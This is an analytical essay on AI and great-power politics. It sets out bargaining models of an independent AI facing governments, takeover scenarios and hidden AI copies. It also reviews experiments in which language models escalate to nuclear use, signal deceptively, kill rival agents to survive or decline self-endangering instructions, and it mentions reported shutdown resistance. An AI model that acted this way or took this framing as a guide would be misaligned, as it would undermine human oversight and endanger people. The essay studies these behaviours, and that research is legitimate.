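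Structural realists would also object that wealth is not the same as security. South Korea became rich partly by selling to the United States, whose economy remained far larger, but the United States had also promised to protect it. People with 1 per cent of the world's resources might live very well and still have no defence against an AI that owned the rest. Waltz expected states to ask who would gain more from cooperation, and a government that saw an AI gaining much faster might stop trading with it before the AI could outgrow the state.

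To reduce this danger, Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to copy or improve themselves without oversight, and would make their other rights depend on good behaviour. That might work while the law could still be enforced against them, but an independent AI could copy itself without anyone's permission.

### Commitments that only AIs could make

The government in the two-year example attacked because the AI could not bind itself to be generous next year. If the AI gave the government all of this year's pot and could prove that it would hand over 0.5 of next year's, the government would get 1.5 from peace and 1.44 from war. Peace would then be possible even though the AI was about to become much stronger.

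DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), considers two AIs that might be able to make such commitments to each other. Each chooses a program that decides what the AI demands and what it does if talks fail, and this program can take the other AI's program into account. For example, one AI might demand everything if it could prove that the other would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. Developers might make such commitments possible by training an AI to follow a rule and using tools that let others check that it will.

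States have few ways to make promises that others can rely on. A government can sign a treaty or put troops on an ally's border, but its successor can abandon the treaty and bring the troops home. Self-help is necessary in Waltz's theory partly because no state can rely on another's promises. AIs that could check each other's programs might rely on each other without a common ruler. This would be a much more important difference from states than the AIs' lack of cities, and it could make an alliance between two AIs firmer than any alliance between states.

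Binding commitments could also cause wars that states would avoid. In the first example, both sides preferred any share for the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 to war. Suppose the AI commits itself to taking at least 0.58 and its opponent commits itself to keeping at least 0.55. Either demand alone could be met in a way that leaves both better off than war, but together they come to 1.13, which is more than there is to divide. If neither side can back down, they fight. An AI might refuse to look at its opponent's commitments, so that the opponent could gain nothing by committing itself first.

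The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that published DiGiovanni's model, is studying ways to make such failures less damaging. It looks for changes to bargaining strategies that would leave every party better off, whatever their original strategies were. For instance, two AIs might agree that if their demands clashed, they would divide what they were contesting according to their chances of winning a war, instead of fighting one.

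DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither AI has private information. Both assumptions are doubtful for an AI dealing with a government. Officials might be unable to check the AI's program themselves, or to know whether the AI had hidden copies that ran a different one. The AI would have just as much trouble trusting the officials. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore recommends considering deals that both sides can complete and check soon, so that the AI need not depend on long-term human promises. Such deals would do little to address a shift in power that took years.

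### Many states and very unequal power

Most of these models treat each side as a single rational player. Salib and Goldstein say that copies of an AI with identical goals might act as one, so the simplification may suit an AI better than people. A model that treats humanity as one player assumes a united front, which Waltz would expect to be hard to maintain because humanity has no common government.

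The models are also of little use for analysing an AI much stronger than everyone else. Goldstein compares this case to people stepping on anthills, where there is nothing to bargain over. In his model, an AI certain to win would still leave people up to a fifth of what is at stake if war would destroy that much. If it could win without destroying anything, it would have no reason to leave them anything. People who could no longer win could therefore still protect themselves for a time if they could destroy things the AI wanted, such as power stations and chip factories.

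*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) addresses the same problem without assuming that people and AI negotiate. In its model, people influence an AI through the labour, chips and other resources they supply and through the harm they can do to it. An AI that made its own chips and could protect its factories would have little to fear or gain from people. Its treatment of them would then depend mainly on whether it cared about them, which is a fact about the unit that can't be derived from its position or the distribution of power.

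## How current AI models behave when they act as states or face threats to survival

The formal models of war and trade rest on assumptions about what each side wants. Experiments with existing AI systems can show what those systems choose when a rival threatens them in a game. Typically, a researcher tells a language model that it leads a state, describes a crisis and asks for its next move. The model has no data centres to protect and loses nothing if its fictional state is destroyed, so these games are only indirect evidence about an AI acting for itself. Still, until an independent AI exists, they are one of the few ways to observe something other than a human making a great power's decisions.

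### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play one another. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two states in the game, Alpha and Beta, resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads to Beta's 347, but Beta had 140 army divisions to Alpha's 16. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and an actual action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Nuclear-level actions also carried a small risk of an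 accident that made them more severe than intended, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

Nine games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. A side could also win outright by gaining enough territory, and all but one of these 12 games ended that way, half of them well before the deadline. The deadline reversed the ranking of the models. These are their wins, leaving out the games against copies:

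| | No deadline | Deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

Claude built up trust while the stakes were low, when its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, then used that trust in the more dangerous stages, when it usually went further than it had announced. When there was no deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly promised restraint and kept its promise, and its opponents took territory from it. In every game with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons. In one contest with Claude over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", launched a limited strike and won.

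In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in limited strikes on military targets. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic attack on cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into a full attack. Claude often threatened such an attack but never carried one out. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

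Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence but never conceded or withdrew. Human leaders do make concessions in nuclear crises. In 1962, for example, Khrushchev removed Soviet missiles from Cuba in return for an American promise not to invade and a secret promise to remove missiles from Turkey. Payne finds the models' refusal puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may have made escalation easier for them to learn than giving in.

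A simpler explanation is that the rules of the game gave a player that wanted to win little reason to concede. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force between the two actions, so a side that conceded while its opponent attacked lost more than it would have by standing still. Players could not trade a concession for a promise, as Khrushchev did, and deaths did not count against the winner. The models could not see the number attached to each action, but they could see territory changing hands. The result is therefore weaker evidence about whether these models can compromise than it first appears.

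### Whether the results count against structural realism

Payne argues that the character of the players mattered more than the structure. He takes structural realism to predict that states with similar capabilities behave similarly, whoever leads them. The best evidence for his argument comes from a scenario in which allies are watching to see whether each leader stands firm. When Claude played Gemini, the crisis escalated to threats against cities and ended in 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, with the same forces and briefing, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons.

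Waltz did not predict this, because he offered no theory of individual decisions. He did expect many states to act foolishly and suffer for it. GPT-5.2's games without a deadline support that expectation, since the model held back against aggressive rivals and lost every time. Payne agrees, writing that the realist critique of such restraint applies "with full force".

A bigger difficulty is that Payne never varied the structure in the tournament. Every game had two great powers, with the same arsenals and no authority above them. The models behaved differently under the same structure, so the choice of model evidently matters, but these results don't show how much structure matters. To find that out, Payne would have had to give one state far larger forces in some games, or add a third state.

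Two-player games also leave out most of what Waltz relied on. Neither state can seek an ally, so each can balance only internally. The loser neither disappears nor reforms its army. Prussia's neighbours copied its general staff because they remembered its victories in 1866 and 1870, but GPT-5.2 began each game with no memory of the last, so it could not learn from four defeats.

The models were also playing human leaders. The briefing describes President Alpha as a young, Harvard-educated leader who worries about looking weak after early setbacks in foreign policy. It describes Premier Beta as a cunning, unpredictable leader who rose from humble origins and likes dramatic gestures. The two closely resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev. Gemini once justified a nuclear demonstration by writing that its reputation "as Premier Beta" depended on refusing to be intimidated.

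Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role, which is a good answer to the worry that the briefing decided the outcome. But every model was still playing a Cold War statesman, and the tournament shows how differently three models play that role. An independent AI would have no such role to play, unless it had learned from human writing that great powers behave this way.

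Payne also found that GPT-5.2 behaved like a different leader when it faced a deadline. The player's character cannot explain this change, because the model was the same in both cases. A deadline is part of the situation, but not part of the structure in Waltz's sense. Payne cannot fully separate its effect from the rest of the story, because the scenarios with deadlines were also more frightening. In one, the model was warned that the enemy was about to launch a first strike. In another, it was told that defeat would mean the overthrow of the government and prison or execution for its leaders.

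### Other tests with models as governments

The first widely discussed experiments of this kind date from 2024. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues had models such as GPT-4 run eight imaginary nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern. Some entered arms races, which look like internal balancing, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and varied strongly with changes to the scenario.

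Newer models do not always escalate. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports three small tests at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a long-running border dispute, and AI players on both sides set their own aims. In the first test, the players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons that shifted the balance slightly in its favour, and the players de-escalated without a demonstration. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

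In these games a new goal mattered more than a change in the balance of power. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and make only cautious claims. Their players could also write any move, whereas Payne's had to choose from a list, and either difference could explain why theirs were calmer. If League and Dawson are right about goals, the result matters for an independent AI because nobody would set its objectives at the start of a crisis. It would act like Red in the second game or the third depending on whether it wanted something that only a rival could give up.

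*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) traces the escalation to what models have read. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because a deterrent works only if others believe in it. They express their doubts in private meetings, which models cannot read about. Panda and Reddie conclude that these games provide evidence about language models but little about how human leaders would behave. That makes the games relevant to how an AI would act for itself, but games that did not ask models to imitate humans would provide better evidence.

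League and Dawson found an extreme case of an AI repeating what it had learned from books. In a set of Napoleonic war games, the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Such a player is not responding to its position, but its behaviour could still look like good evidence for realism if the historical state it was copying had behaved as realists expect.

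In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, in which models made single decisions. They wrote 151 scenarios and put them to eight models, including GPT-5.2, with different countries in the leading role. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of answers, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

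Part of the difference between this and the nuclear use in 95 per cent of Payne's games arises because each game gave the players many chances to use a nuclear weapon. The games had two players and averaged about 16 turns. If each player had a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, at least one would do so in nearly half the games. The rest of the difference probably comes from the pressure that builds up during a long crisis and from the rules that rewarded escalation.

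Jensen and colleagues also found that a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. In about a quarter of cases, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Payne compared different players in the same scenario using one game for each pair, so another run might have come out differently.

The models' choices also depended on which country had the leading role. In otherwise identical scenarios, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States, averaged across models. This gap could reflect the countries' strategic positions as well as their identities. North Korea and Pakistan (which had the second-highest share) both face rivals with stronger conventional forces, and a realist would expect such states to rely more on nuclear threats. In a sample of answers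 that Jensen and colleagues reviewed, a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first, which suggests that the models were also repeating what they had learned about each country's doctrine.

At least 99 per cent of the time, each model advised countries such as Japan, Ukraine and Iran against seeking nuclear weapons, which is one of the main forms of self-help. Waltz argued in 2012 that an Iranian bomb would probably make the Middle East more stable, because it would balance Israel's. An adviser that reasoned mainly from a country's position would presumably favour a bomb at least occasionally. The models' answers are closer to the official view of most governments and to most of what people have written about the spread of nuclear weapons.

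Models can also be less coercive than theory predicts. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), language models played governments in a dispute over Greenland. A simple game between the United States and Denmark, with no outside enforcement, predicts that the United States will apply pressure and Denmark will give in, but the models cooperated 87 per cent of the time. They may have been following their training or norms about how allies usually behave, and a model playing the United States was already secure.

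### Changing the number of players and their power

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, did what Payne had not done and varied the situation one feature at a time. In the basic game, two players repeatedly choose, at the same moment, whether to attack or do nothing. The outcomes rank as they do in Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, so a player does best by attacking one that holds back, but both prefer peace to attacking each other. Any attack ends the game. Chupilkin ran this game 20 times with each of four models, then ran it again with a third player, with a known end after ten rounds, and with a channel for public messages. The share of games that ended in war was:

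| | Two players | Three players | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| **Gemini** | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| **Sonnet** | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |

Adding a third player made war more likely for every model, which fits Waltz's view that a world with more than two great powers is more dangerous. Some of the increase is automatic, since there are more players who could attack. But the share of players that attacked also rose, from 49 per cent with two players to 62 per cent with three, so individual players seem to have become more aggressive.

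The choice of model made a much larger difference than the third player did. In the two-player games, GPT-5 nearly always ended up at war and Anthropic's Sonnet never did. Taken alone, those results suggest that the kind of unit decides almost everything. But every model, including Sonnet, went to war every time in the games with a known end, which suggests that the kind of unit matters little.

Several models explained the result for games with a known end using a textbook argument, backward induction. Nobody has a reason to hold back in the last round, because there is no future cooperation to protect. If everyone will attack in round ten, holding back in round nine is pointless too, and so on back to the first round. States rarely know when their dealings with a rival will end. An AI might know if it expected a government to be able to destroy it by a certain date, and if it had learned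 the same argument, it might attack early.

Chupilkin's players could not arm, hide or form alliances, so they could not balance. They also had almost no time to learn about each other, since 51 of the 52 wars in the basic game began in the first round. The experiment therefore shows how models treat a stranger under different rules. This is useful for thinking about an AI's first dealings with states, but it provides little evidence about socialization.

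*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) comes closest to testing Waltz's main variable because it varies the distribution of power. Four agents draw on a shared resource for twelve rounds, and some have the right to go first or to take more. Cooperation among the models was fragile when power was unequal. So a model's position could change its behavior even though the model stayed the same, much as Waltz would expect. But the weaker agents had no way to talk, punish anyone or form a coalition, so they could not do what he expects of weaker states, which is to balance against stronger ones.

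Other simulations allow more of this. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, put agents in a world with limited food and land, where each day they could farm, trade or fight. Survival was their main motive. At first they robbed one another freely, but they then made agreements, handed enforcement to a common ruler and lived in peace. *MASS* (2026) reports a similar result from a simulation that began without a state. The agents spent about 23 per cent of their resources on conflict under anarchy and less than 10 per cent once a government had emerged.

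In *Artificial Leviathan*, an experiment by Dai and colleagues inspired by Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), the agents set up a ruler. States under anarchy have not done this, and Waltz thought they would resist anyone who tried to rule them. Hobbes thought anarchy was more bearable between states than between individuals, because people without a ruler live in constant fear, while kings can be permanent enemies and still protect their subjects' work. An agent in *Artificial Leviathan* is like Hobbes's individual, because a single neighbour can ruin it. An AI with one undefended data centre would be in a similar position and might gladly accept a protector, but an AI spread over many countries and able to retaliate would have less need of one. The agents may also have set up a ruler because their training data included Hobbes.

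In Emergence World, agents live together in a simulated town for weeks of simulated time. They can work, vote and pass laws, but also steal, hit one another and burn down buildings. According to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), the outcome depended heavily on the model behind the agents. In a town run on Grok, all ten agents died within four days, amid extreme violence. A Gemini town was also violent, but all ten agents survived. All the agents in a GPT-5-mini town died with little violence, and three survived in a town with a mixture of models. Since the towns were alike, the differences presumably came from the agents, although chance can matter a great deal when one early murder or fire affects everything that follows.

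These worlds are better than Payne's games for studying selection because their agents can die. But selection changes a population only if the survivors differ from the dead and pass on the difference. Where every agent runs on the same model, the survivors have the same dispositions as the dead. A town with a mix of models comes closer to meeting these conditions, and it would help to know which models the three survivors ran on and whether the others would have copied them.

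None of this shows whether AI players would join the weaker side against a strong one. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) directly asks models to choose between balancing against a rising power and alternatives such as joining it or leaving others to balance. A model might choose balancing because so many textbooks recommend it. A game in which nobody mentioned balancing would be better evidence. One candidate is the board game Diplomacy, in which seven powers compete, alliances shift and players can be eliminated. Payne notes that language models have negotiated impressively in Diplomacy but have also shown a worrying tendency to deceive. However, every player's goal under the rules is to conquer most of the map, so the game builds in the ambition that realists disagree about.

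### Whether models try to stay alive

When a model plays a state in a war game, the state can fall without anything happening to the model. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tried to make the threat apply more directly to the model. They put models into a world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents compete for food on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stands still. It gains 50 from a food source and dies if it runs out of energy. Agents can also share energy, use 150 units to produce offspring, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions explain these rules but don't tell the agents to stay alive.

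In the harshest version, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o killed the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in half. The other five models never attacked. One of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave away some of its energy in 83 per cent of trials. An agent that killed its neighbour gained only about 20 more turns before it starved.

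Another test measured whether agents would follow an instruction that endangered their survival. The agents were told to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When poison lay across the path and the instructions warned that stepping on it would soon be fatal, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied only a third of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

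Masumori and Ikegami conclude that human writing is full of reasoning about survival and that models absorb it in training. They also mention that AI systems have been observed resisting shutdown elsewhere. Their own results suggest that some models act to stay alive without being asked to, but not that they do so consistently. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its trials but walked into poison whenever a task required it. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave away energy it needed to live but usually refused to enter the poison. Waltz assumes that states seek to survive in both kinds of situation.

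The poison test is also hard to interpret because an agent might refuse to go either because it wants to live or because it cannot bring back the treasure if it dies on the way. The second motive is the one behind instrumental convergence. The two would lead to different behaviour later, since an agent that cared only about the task would have no objection to dying once it had delivered the treasure.

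The samples are also small. The percentages and their spread fit six trials for each model, so 83 per cent means five out of six. When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o attacked in only one trial out of six. They take this as a sign that the earlier attacks reflected a real survival instinct. But if the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. And if the sentence did stop the attacks, the model's attachment to survival is weak, since few people would stop defending themselves because somebody called it a game.

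Unlike these agents, an independent AI would have something real to lose and a long record of its own actions. The Sugarscape agents remembered only their last three steps. The experiment can show that some models already have the habits needed for self-preservation, but not that these habits would combine into a lasting policy of protecting hardware, money and allies.

### Training and situation

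Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from its training. Developers commonly train models to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly, which may teach them to avoid anything that sounds aggressive. The deadline weakened this restraint, but GPT-5.2 still described its strikes as limited to military targets and never chose all-out war itself. Payne therefore thinks that training raised the model's threshold for escalation but didn't rule escalation out, though nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

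Models often don't show the consistent character across experiments that we would expect if training had fixed one. Anthropic's Sonnet fought no wars in Chupilkin's two-player games, but Claude Sonnet 4 used nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games in Payne's study. GPT-5 went to war in 95 per cent of Chupilkin's two-player games, while GPT-5.2 was the most restrained player in Payne's games when there was no deadline. Differences between versions may explain some of this. But a government that had tested an AI in one kind of crisis would have badly misjudged how it would behave in another.

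Research at Anthropic gives some reason to think that values can carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is different from facing a dilemma. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on cases that closely resembled the test was less useful, because it improved the score on that test but not on separate audits.

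Jack Lindsey was less encouraging in a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some kinds of training carried over much better than others. A fictional dilemma is also much closer to what developers can rehearse than a confrontation between an independent AI and two nuclear powers. Developers could train a model on imaginary versions of that confrontation, but they could not check the result against a real one until it was too late to correct.

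If an AI's values did carry over, one would have to know them to predict its conduct, and its position among the great powers would explain less. If they did not, the pressures Waltz describes might still not determine what it did. The models that Jensen and colleagues tested often gave different answers to the same question under the same pressure, so an AI whose training had failed in a new situation might be erratic. Other powers would then have reason to arm against it whatever it intended, and it might respond in ways that neither they nor Waltz could have predicted.
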